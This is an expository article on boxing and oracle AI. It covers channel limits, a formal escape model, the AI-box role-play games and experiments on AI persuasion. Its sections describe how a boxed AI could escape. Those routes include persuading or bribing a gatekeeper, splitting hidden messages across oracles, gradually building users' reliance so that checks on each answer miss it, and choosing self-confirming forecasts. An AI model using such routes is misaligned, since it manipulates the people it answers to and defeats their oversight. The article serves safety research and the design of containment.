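# Restricting the communication channels of boxed and oracle AI systems

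## What does it mean to box an AI and leave it one channel?

Boxing is a proposed safety measure for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The operators run the system on isolated hardware, give it no access to the internet or machinery, and leave it a single channel to the outside, which they control. An oracle is a boxed AI whose only action is to answer questions. Writers on boxing mostly have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Boxing appeals to them because it might let people benefit from such a system without first making sure that it shares their goals. The channel is the weak point because a capable system can influence the world through what it tells people.

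Suppose an investment fund owns an oracle. An employee types in the names of 32 companies and asks which company's shares will do best over the coming week. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this kind of question as an example. The oracle prints one name and a page of reasons. A week later, a program ranks the 32 companies and gives the oracle a reward, a number it is designed to maximise. The reward is 1 if the oracle's choice came first, 0 if it came last, and a proportionate figure in between. An episode runs from the question to the reward. The printout is the output channel, the route by which the AI's answers reach people or other machines. The employee is the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it, in this case by plugging in a network cable.

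Channels vary widely in how much information they can carry, which is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two options, so a sender with k bits can pick out one of 2^k messages. The company's name is one of 32, or 2^5, so it carries five bits. The page of reasons holds 2,500 characters, which take up 20,000 bits when stored at eight bits each.

If the fund closed the output channel altogether, the box's safety would depend only on how secure its walls were, but the AI would be useless because nobody could learn its answers. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that carries information important enough to matter without giving the AI a way to manipulate its operators.

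### Where the idea came from

The argument is older than the name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was answering the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge had little doubt, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. (At that ratio, a minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner.)

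In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal of a "leakproof singularity", in which people create advanced AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He concluded that a perfect version is impossible or at least pointless, since anyone who observes the simulated world lets information out of it. He also worried about information leaking in, because a system that had read enough human writing could work out what to say to its keepers. He still favoured imperfect boxes for early systems. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) restated the task as the "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that might at least delay the harm.

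The word "oracle" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a community reference page. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its first long treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They reviewed the available methods of control and judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Their work separates physical confinement from limits on information, and a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sets out the division. Physical measures include a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), a concrete bunker, explosives under a gatekeeper's control and a ban on moving parts. The companion paper prefers crude precautions to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but cannot break through a wall without limbs. The informational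 measures, which the paper calls "epistemic", govern what the AI can learn and what it can tell people. Operators can limit its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", reset it after each run so that it has no time to form long plans, run it inside several layers of simulated computer, or restrict its input. The paper rates input limits as the least useful because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question. Bostrom kept the division in later work. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his account of boxing as "physical or informational containment".

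*Risks and mitigation strategies* gives two reasons to box an oracle even if a clever enough one could talk its way out. First, physical confinement prevents a whole class of escapes, especially those in which the AI builds something, and leaves only those that depend on people. Second, an oracle is easier to specify than an AI that acts for itself. Political and religious groups that would never agree on what values to give an autonomous machine could all agree that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. The second reason is only partly persuasive, because requiring accurate answers raises problems of its own.

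Bengio and colleagues (2025) revived the idea under another name. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a "Scientist AI" trained to answer queries and to have no goals in the world, and they trace it back to the earlier oracle papers.

### The escape model

In a paper revised in 2018, Armstrong and O'Rourke first assume that the physical box is perfect, so the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They then ask what happens in that case.

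In their model, the oracle receives a question and makes a single move, choosing one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Each of the ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ ends the episode with some reward. The output e leads, through some chain of human reactions, to the oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward, strictly more than any ordinary output can earn. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks e, however good its honest answer would have been, even if e is the only such output among the 2^20,000 different messages that a page of text allows.

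The oracle in the model doesn't need malice to output e. It gives whichever output scores highest, whether that is e or the name of the best company.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say they chose these assumptions to be pessimistic. They wrote that nobody knew how powerful AI would become or when, how best to model it, how easily answers alone can manipulate people, or what precautions people would take. They therefore treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and assume that e exists, reasoning that a design that works in the hardest case will also work in easier ones. This seems right as an argument about safety, but it doesn't estimate how likely any particular system is to escape, and a restriction built for the worst case may discard more useful output than a weaker system would require.

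In this model, a designer can intervene in two ways. The designer can remove e from the set by letting the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have vetted, or leave e available but make it worthless by rewarding the oracle only on the rare occasions when a random "erasure" hides its answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design of each kind.

A model with one move leaves out time. It treats escape as a single event, whereas escape in the broader sense covers any outcome in which the AI gains more influence than its operators meant to give it, and influence can build up with nobody releasing anything. *Risks and mitigation strategies* had already noted that an oracle might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns this worry into mathematics.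 Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. After each message it changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Take η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, figures chosen only for illustration. A person who starts out ignoring the AI follows it in 10% of their behaviour after one message and in about 54% after ten, and the fraction levels off at two thirds. Each message can be harmless taken alone. In Oberman's model a message can even recommend what the person was going to do anyway and still deepen reliance, so that a check on each answer separately would find nothing.

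Whether an oracle benefits from building reliance depends on how far ahead its reward extends. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy is simply to answer when a session lasts fifteen rounds, but to cultivate dependence when it lasts sixteen. The exact threshold is specific to that example, but it shows why so many oracle designs require short episodes with the reward settled at the end of each. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out the person who infers something from the advice and forms a different plan, which is how a careful reader would use an oracle.

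### Three routes from an answer to harm

The escape model doesn't specify how e works. There are at least three routes, and a restriction that closes one can leave another open.

**Persuasion** means giving the gatekeeper reasons to release the oracle, or to do something else that its operators would have refused. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail. *Risks and mitigation strategies* adds that altruism is no defence, because an advanced oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease as easily as a private reward. The evidence that persuasion works on people begins with role-play games in which a human played the AI and some gatekeepers gave in. It generally requires messages long enough for an argument or an offer, and usually several turns of conversation.

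An oracle can hide a message in its choice of words or numbers, intended for another machine or a later run of itself, without affecting the person who reads the answer. The channel's capacity matters most for this risk. An oracle restricted to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" sends about 1.6 bits per answer. If the operators also let it state a probability to three significant figures, the digits alone allow 900 combinations, or nearly ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. If the operators cannot check the first half before they receive the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message.

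**Harmful content** does harm when people believe the answer or act on it, even if the wording is neutral. A design for a useful machine may contain what *Risks and mitigation strategies* calls a "poison pill", a flaw that the machine's builders cannot detect. Sound advice can also do harm. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a defender learns enough from an AI's advice to sabotage the attacker. The two have then swapped roles, and it is no longer clear whom the AI should help.

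Forecasts are another example of this route, because announcing a forecast can make it come true or bring it closer to the truth. In a toy example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the company would have earned 6 without a forecast, it earns 7.8 when the oracle announces 6. The forecast that proves exactly right is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy would therefore announce 10.5 and raise the company's profit by 75%, even though it isn't rewarded for profit.

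That example has only one self-confirming answer, but some questions have more. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. If the oracle announces 10%, the chance of success becomes 10%, and if it announces 90%, the chance becomes 90%. Since both answers would be accurate, the oracle needs some other basis for choosing between them, and that choice changes the company's prospects. Social scientists had argued since the 1920s about public predictions that alter what they predict. The oracle case adds a predictor capable enough to choose among the self-confirming ones.

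Persuasion and hidden messages are dangers to plan for only if the system has something to gain from its effect on the world, but content can be harmful even when the system has no such motive. Bengio and colleagues raise the problem of self-fulfilling predictions for an oracle that is only trying to be correct.

For example, if the fund lets the oracle give only a company name, without the page of reasons, the oracle loses nearly all its room for persuasion and most of its room for a hidden message. The name can still move the share price. The main restrictions divide up as follows.

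| Restriction | Route it is aimed at | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers: the oracle picks from a short list written in advance | Persuasion and hidden messages | An answer that makes itself true |
| Bandwidth cap: a limit on bits per answer or per unit of time | Persuasion and hidden messages | A message spread over many answers |
| Delay: people receive the answer only after a set wait | Persuasion, by breaking up live conversation | A text that persuades on one reading |
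| Filter: a person or program checks or rewrites the answer first | Hidden messages and harmful designs | Anything the checker cannot recognise |
| Counterfactual oracle: reward only when nobody reads the answer | The incentive behind all three routes, self-fulfilling predictions above all | Harm from an honest answer that people act on |

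## Can people be talked into releasing a boxed AI?

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their escape model that some message would get an oracle released. Many people have doubted this, because a gatekeeper can always say no. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, began testing this objection with a role-play called the AI-box game. One person plays a boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They talk by text, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out.

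### The dispute

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who proposed to box an advanced AI until it convinced them it was safe. He replied that a superintelligence would talk them into releasing it, however secure the box was. They answered that they couldn't imagine anything it could say to change their minds. In July 2002, Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the game was meant to show they were wrong.

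These people concluded that no persuasive argument existed because they couldn't think of one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, objects that they just hadn't found one yet. If someone feels sure that nothing could persuade them, and an ordinary human then persuades them in a single evening's game, they have little reason to trust the same feeling about a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky wrote that the game, unlike ordinary role-playing, did not have to give both sides a fair chance. He said that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

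Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002. Yudkowsky promised him $10 if he kept the AI in, but Russell let it out. David McFadzean, who played in July for $20, knew that Russell had given in and said that this proved nothing. He let the AI out too. Yudkowsky announced the results on the mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments*.

### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules, a minimum of two hours and secrecy about the conversation. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol for anyone who wanted to play again:

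- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI player for the agreed minimum time. The AI cannot lose before then unless its player concedes, and the game can run on for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to talk.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Nor does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could use to get out.
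- The AI player may lie and manipulate inside the game, but may not offer or threaten anything outside it.
- A single gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI. The gatekeeper may not consult friends during the game or make the AI convince a committee.
- The AI player decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one, and cannot then announce that it killed the patients.
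- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character.
- Afterwards the players report only the outcome, unless both agree to say more.

If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player agrees, immediately announces that the week has passed, and continues the conversation.

Skipping the week-long wait makes sense in a game that has to finish in an evening, but it means the player continues a moment later in the same state of mind. A gatekeeper who really waited could sleep, reread the conversation and show it to a colleague.

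One gatekeeper's experience suggests that a real wait would have made a difference. In 2013 a LessWrong user called SoundLogic released an AI played by another user, Tuxedage. In the discussion below Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, readers asked whether SoundLogic stood by the decision. SoundLogic wanted to see how it felt after a week or so, and later, "after a fair bit of thought", answered no. SoundLogic described the lapse as a phase that lasted quite a while, so the wait would have had to be longer than that to keep the AI in its box.

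Other rules work against the AI. An AI that gets its keepers to build from a dangerous blueprint has escaped in the broad sense, but it hasn't won the game. The game therefore tests only persuasion, and only against one person who must decide without help. A real AI might still trick a gatekeeper it couldn't persuade, and a box might hold even if one gatekeeper gave in, provided its operators had to wait or agree among themselves before releasing the AI. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, and one in which a judge decides whether the AI has slipped its keepers a harmful gift, but he left others to run them.

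### The record

After the first two games, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. The later gatekeepers stood to pay as much as $5,000 of their own money if they released the AI, while Russell and McFadzean had each given up only a small payment. Yudkowsky played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped. He wrote in 2008 that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

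Justin Corwin reported a series of 26 games in 2002. He approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him, and he set no time limit. According to LessWrong's reference page on boxing, Corwin's gatekeepers released the AI in many of the games but not all. A reader commenting on Tuxedage's post recalled that everyone gave in except one woman, who thought AI research immoral and refused to discuss it past a certain point, but warned that this memory was "extremely fallible". Corwin's is by far the largest set of games, but it is weak evidence without a firm tally or any details of the conversations.

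Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013. In September he won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, then lost twice more as the AI. He later announced another win as the AI and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That record includes his win as the gatekeeper, so as the AI he won two games and lost three.

pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes a win as the AI and, unusually, includes the log, part of which the players had to reconstruct from memory. In a later game, which Double describes in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, the AI player ran out of ideas and forfeited. The most recent report comes from a gatekeeper who lost, datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The AI player was datawitch's housemate, Ra.

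| When | AI player | Gatekeeper | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Gatekeeper gets $10 for holding out | Release |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Gatekeeper gets $20 for holding out | Release |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Stakes in the thousands | Release |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Stakes in the thousands | No release |
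| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | "D. Alex" | Stakes in the thousands | No release |
| 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | No time limit | Release in many games, not all |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong user | Tuxedage's first game | No release |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Tuxedage's win as gatekeeper | No release |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Tuxedage's rules | Release |
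| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won; 2½ hours | No release |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Same stakes; 5 hours | No release |
| By December 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Outcome only | Release |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Tuxedage's rules; log published | Release |
| Undated | Double | DaemonicSigil | No money; a witness | No release |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | No money; about 4 hours | Release |

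Excluding Corwin's series, the AI player won seven of fourteen games. The rules varied, sometimes in ways that mattered. Yudkowsky's protocol allows a gatekeeper to reply to every message with a single letter and to read other websites during the game. Tuxedage banned both and required the gatekeeper to read and consider what the AI wrote, which must have helped the AI. Against Alexei, he accepted a change that favored the gatekeeper, who was allowed to decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI argued that people were dying every day without its help, Alexei could reply that nobody was dying in the imaginary world.

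### How far the reports can be trusted

On his page about the game, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* is more critical, objecting that secrecy goes against scientific method, that Yudkowsky won against his own followers and lost to outsiders, and that his page lists only the two early wins. The page does leave out the losses, although he reported them himself in 2008. "Follower" is also a poor description of McFadzean, who came to the game rejecting the claim that Yudkowsky wanted to prove.

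Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected readers to say that they would never have given in, and so to learn nothing about themselves. People who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to explain the result away. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from telling whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real box. A commenter on datawitch's account suggests that the gatekeeper may have taken a bribe to report a release, or may have wanted the public to worry more about AI. A gatekeeper with the second motive does some good by releasing a pretend AI, but wouldn't have that reason to release a real one.

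Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the game, and says he had no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Carl Shulman, who released the AI in the third game, gives a better argument against collusion, which is that Yudkowsky would hardly have gone on to play and lose two expensive games if he had arranged his wins. The losses show that he mistakenly thought he could win them honestly.

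There were ways to check the games without publishing everything. In 2002, Hal Finney proposed on the mailing list that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before a game, so that everyone could see how firm the refusal was. The commenter on datawitch's account suggested that a trusted reader read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the gatekeeper had given in to win attention for AI safety. Readers checked two of Tuxedage's games in a similar way. Alexei read the log of the anonymous gatekeeper's win and confirmed that the game was real and followed the rules, and another reader did the same for SoundLogic's defeat.

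The response to pinkgothic's log bears out part of Yudkowsky's prediction. One reader wrote that they would never do what this gatekeeper did if they were worried that the AI might be hostile. But they found the log convincing evidence of what would happen with a real boxed AI, because somebody would release it as soon as it seemed conscious and not obviously evil. Another reader, who had never been persuaded that the secret games were genuine, accepted that this one was, but still found the result hard to believe. Publishing the log seems to have created more belief than doubt. pinkgothic had at first assumed that Yudkowsky would disapprove, but asked and learned that this was a misreading.

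Unreported games are a more serious problem for the tally. Gatekeepers who hold out have little to write about, because everyone expects that result. In the comments on datawitch's account of a single loss, three people said they had once played the gatekeeper and won, and one of them suggested publication bias. Adding their games changes the AI's record from seven wins in fourteen games to seven in seventeen, and nobody knows how many more games went unreported. Tuxedage himself thought in 2013 that a win by the AI was the exception.

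Publication bias can't easily explain Yudkowsky's own results, because he reported all five of his games. If he had only a 1% chance of persuading each gatekeeper when he played the AI, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about one in 100,000. Even if a few hundred other people had played five games each and kept quiet about losing, luck would still be a poor explanation. If the reports are honest, some people who felt certain they would hold out had a much higher than 1% chance of giving in. The calculation doesn't cover people who would never agree to play.

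### Does the money explain the losses?

In five of the games in the table, the gatekeeper had hundreds or thousands of dollars to lose by giving in. These were Yudkowsky's last three games and Tuxedage's games against Alexei and the first anonymous gatekeeper. Only Shulman released the AI. (Tuxedage's last win may be an exception, since he had announced a price of $3,000 for any further game and another $3,000 if he won.)

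Shulman thinks the stakes explain the pattern. He writes that he intended to be indifferent to the money in his own game because he wanted to see the methods. He believes Yudkowsky could not win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that beating Shulman made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two games. Russell Wallace's comment on his own game fits this account. According to RationalWiki, he said he treated release as a serious question throughout, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it."

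Five games are too few to show whether the stakes made the difference, and the games also differed in other ways. Alexei had altered the rules and had to leave when the time ran out, which Tuxedage partly blamed for his defeat. The anonymous gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's published advice and used deceptive tactics of his own. He thought there was a large chance he would have given in if the advice had been less detailed. If he was right, preparation protected him at least as much as the money did. That is encouraging for anyone training real gatekeepers, though they would have less to study if nobody had seen the AI's methods before.

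Some people remain confident that having enough money at stake would stop a gatekeeper from releasing the AI. A commenter on datawitch's account offered to play the gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player with a better than one in eleven chance of winning would make money on average at those odds.

It isn't obvious whether larger or smaller stakes make the game more realistic. Larger stakes may be closer to the real situation in one respect, since the gatekeeper of a real superintelligence would have far more to lose than $5,000. But a cash bet also gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI. A player who came to believe that release would be best for the imaginary world would still keep the money by refusing, whereas a real gatekeeper with that belief would have a reason to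 release the AI. A real AI could also offer a cure that works, which no player expects to receive. Shulman grants that the rewards for release would be as real as the penalties.

He also still supports boxing. He expects it to work better on systems that are only modestly superintelligent, but thinks it takes few resources and could help with a wider range of systems. He thinks the games provide a little evidence but don't show that boxing is useless.

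### Prison guards

Prisoners have strong reasons to talk their way out, plenty of time and daily contact with guards, yet guards very rarely let them go. A commenter raised this objection to datawitch's conclusions. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, had made the same point earlier in Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, posting as Arenamontanus. He called real prisoners a "nice counterexample" and credited a colleague with the idea.

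Sandberg's explanation was that a prisoner has to get past a whole system, not just one guard. A prison can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions, and a guard who has been persuaded still has to get the prisoner past others who haven't. Another participant noted that prison psychologists talk to inmates all the time but never hold the keys. Yudkowsky's protocol removes these protections because the same person talks to the AI, is able to release it and is authorized to do so.

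The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. The games suggest that a determined talker can sometimes win over one person, and prisons suggest that an organisation can survive having some persuadable members. An AI developer can choose a setup more like a prison than like the games. But we can infer little from existing prisons about how well one would hold an inmate far cleverer than all its staff. Sandberg pointed out that nobody can prove a box secure against a superintelligence, so its builders would never know whether they were being prudent or wasting their effort. He wanted somebody to run the experiment properly, with published transcripts and a version in which the AI has to persuade a group.

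### What a merely human player lacks

The argument for taking the games seriously is that the AI player is much weaker than a superintelligence would be. datawitch describes Ra, who played the AI, as smart and charismatic, but not excessively so, and Ra had only one evening to persuade the gatekeeper. A superintelligence might have years of eight-hour shifts with a gatekeeper, and it could think faster and know more than any human player. If people of ordinary ability sometimes win with these handicaps, an AI without them should win more often.

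This step is sound but incomplete, because Ra also had advantages that a boxed AI might lack. Ra lived with datawitch and knew the person it had to persuade. Operators could deny a boxed AI such knowledge by keeping gatekeepers anonymous and limiting what the AI reads. datawitch also knew that typing the words of release would not actually release anything. A critic in the comments asked how such a decision could show anything about a person who believed the danger was real. datawitch replied that the lower stakes came with a much easier task, and claimed only "weak evidence".

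datawitch's loss as gatekeeper should count mainly against the gatekeeper's self-confidence. Before the game, datawitch could not imagine giving in to a person of roughly equal ability, and the loss overturned that belief. But datawitch was already sure that a real superintelligence could get out, and says that holding out would not have proved much about resisting one, so the loss can't do much to strengthen the case that a superintelligence would escape.

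Other gatekeepers were equally poor judges of the risk. pinkgothic's gatekeeper put the chance of losing at 0% and lost. Alexei put it at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper at less than 1%. Both won, but said afterwards that they had nearly given in. The AI players were no better at predicting the outcome. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei, before they changed the rules, and an 85% chance against the anonymous gatekeeper, and lost to both.

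Gatekeepers also tended to think that other people were easier to persuade than themselves. pinkgothic's gatekeeper thought a real oracle would have an 80% chance of persuading the average person and a 25% chance of persuading him. Before his game, the anonymous gatekeeper put these chances at 80% and 50%. The games give no reason to trust such confidence when choosing gatekeepers.

### Small chances of release

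Security can fail even if the AI usually fails to persuade the gatekeeper. Someone who disagreed with Shulman argued that if the AI has even a 1% chance of persuading the gatekeeper to release it, and the gatekeeper has the authority to switch off the other precautions, those precautions can't make the box more than 99% secure.

The floor applies to a single attempt, and the risk grows with repetition. If an AI has an independent 1% chance of being released in each conversation, the chance of at least one release in n conversations is 1 − 0.99^n. This exceeds 50% after 69 conversations and reaches about 92% after 250, roughly one per working day for a year. Resetting the AI between conversations would stop it from learning from its failures, but wouldn't change these figures, which already assume that it learns nothing.

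They depend on how the 1% is spread across gatekeepers. It might mean that every gatekeeper gives in once in a hundred conversations, or that one gatekeeper in a hundred gives in at once and the others never do. In the latter case, a firm gatekeeper could talk to the AI for years without adding to the risk. People do seem to differ in this way. DaemonicSigil, who resisted Double's approach easily, guessed that it would work on 15% of LessWrong's users and 20% of the general population. Operators would still have to find out which gatekeepers were firm, and the gatekeepers' own forecasts don't help. A superintelligence might also vary its approach until one worked on a person who had resisted all the others.

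Shulman answered that the total risk also depends on how often the AI tries to escape. A prisoner who has a 1% chance of escaping and faces execution for failing may well not try. His opponent replied that people do attempt such escapes when conditions are bad enough, and that a 1% chance only has to be better than the alternatives. Shulman then proposed making the alternative to escape fairly good.

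To deter an oracle from trying to persuade people to release it, operators would need to limit what it could gain from escaping, and they would need to know what it was trying to maximise. Suppose that, in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, an honest answer gets the oracle a reward of 0.8, a failed attempt at persuasion gets nothing, and persuasion succeeds 1% of the time. The oracle does better to answer honestly unless release is worth more than 80, because 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. Release can't be worth that much if the reward never exceeds 1, even after the oracle escapes and controls its own scoring. But if release lets the oracle collect a reward of 1 every second for a century, attempting escape has a far higher expected reward than answering honestly.

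### A very wide channel

All these games used ordinary text chat, with no limit on the length of a message. Tuxedage's game against Alexei produced about 13,000 words, and the one against the anonymous gatekeeper about 17,000. The shorter transcript takes up more than 600,000 bits, assuming six characters a word and eight bits a character, while an answer that picks one company out of 32 takes five bits.

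The AI players wanted long conversations. Yudkowsky advises anyone playing the AI to ask for at least two hours, because typing is slow. After losing to Alexei, Tuxedage decided that his gatekeepers should keep four hours free even for a two-hour game. He relied on a script of planned arguments and on gradually immersing the gatekeeper in the story, and both took time. datawitch held out past the two-hour mark and would have won if the conversation had stopped there.

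Yudkowsky has suggested a much narrower version, in which the AI may send one line before the gatekeeper is free to destroy it. He gave himself a decent chance of surviving against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI boxed, but he hadn't tried it at the time. The recorded wins all came in long conversations, so they are evidence about the danger of open-ended chat but provide almost no evidence about an oracle that can send only a few words.

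## How persuasive are real AI systems, and does limiting their speed and length help?

The AI-box games tested human persuaders, but several controlled experiments now measure how well AI systems persuade people by text. In one of them, researchers also tested the AI with slower replies and shorter messages. Without these limits, the AI shifted political opinions more than champion debaters did. When limited to a debater's speed and message length, it did about as well as debaters who had trained against it and kept roughly 70% of its original effect.

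### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with unusually strong human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't say whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how many points higher people's final ratings were than the control group's. The AI persuaders were large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers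 instructed them to persuade by providing information.

The human persuaders, except for a baseline group of ordinary online workers, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. Later, 43 of them returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

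| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. There, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching closed about a third of the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, the best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

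The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This lead over humans is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that AI and human persuaders differed by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

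Models still differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two American political issues. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the side it argued for, over and above the control group, while Grok 4 moved 11.8%. In the first experiment, a chat with an AI about college fees for illegal immigrants raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. That comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the video lasted at most a minute and the typical chat had seven exchanges.

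### What the limits on speed and length did

In the first of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words. The AI replied in under a second and averaged 294 words. The researchers suspected that this difference in speed and length explained the AI's lead, so in the second experiment they added a restricted AI, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per message.

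The delay was easy to impose, since software could simply hold each message back. Length was harder because the models followed instructions about it only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day, using the formula

requested length = (51 − p × average so far) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first half of the experiment, for example, they would ask it for (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words in the second half. The final average was 55 words. This controlled the average but allowed individual messages to run over, and it relied on the model to cooperate. Operators of a boxed AI would need software that cuts off every message at a fixed maximum.

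With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Conversations with the restricted AI lasted about 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 before, so the loss didn't come from having fewer exchanges.

Cutting the length of the AI's messages by 81% and making people wait a minute and a half for each one reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%, from about 13.9 points of opinion change to about 9.7. This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, who also moved opinions by about 9.7 points. The restrictions are a complete success if the goal is a fair contest between human and AI campaigners. They are only a modest success for guarding a boxed AI, because the gatekeeper has to withstand the AI's whole effect, even if a champion debater would be equally hard to resist.

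The limit was also a very loose cap on bandwidth. The average message shrank from about 14,000 bits to about 2,600, using the same conversion as for the game transcripts. That is still about 500 times the 5 bits needed to name one of the fund's 32 companies, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with answers that short.

This study also can't separate the effect of speed from that of length, because the researchers restricted both at once. Short messages leave less room for argument, while slow ones give the reader time to think of objections. Either limit could account for most of the 30%. The fundraising experiment didn't test these limits, so it doesn't show how much they would have reduced donations.

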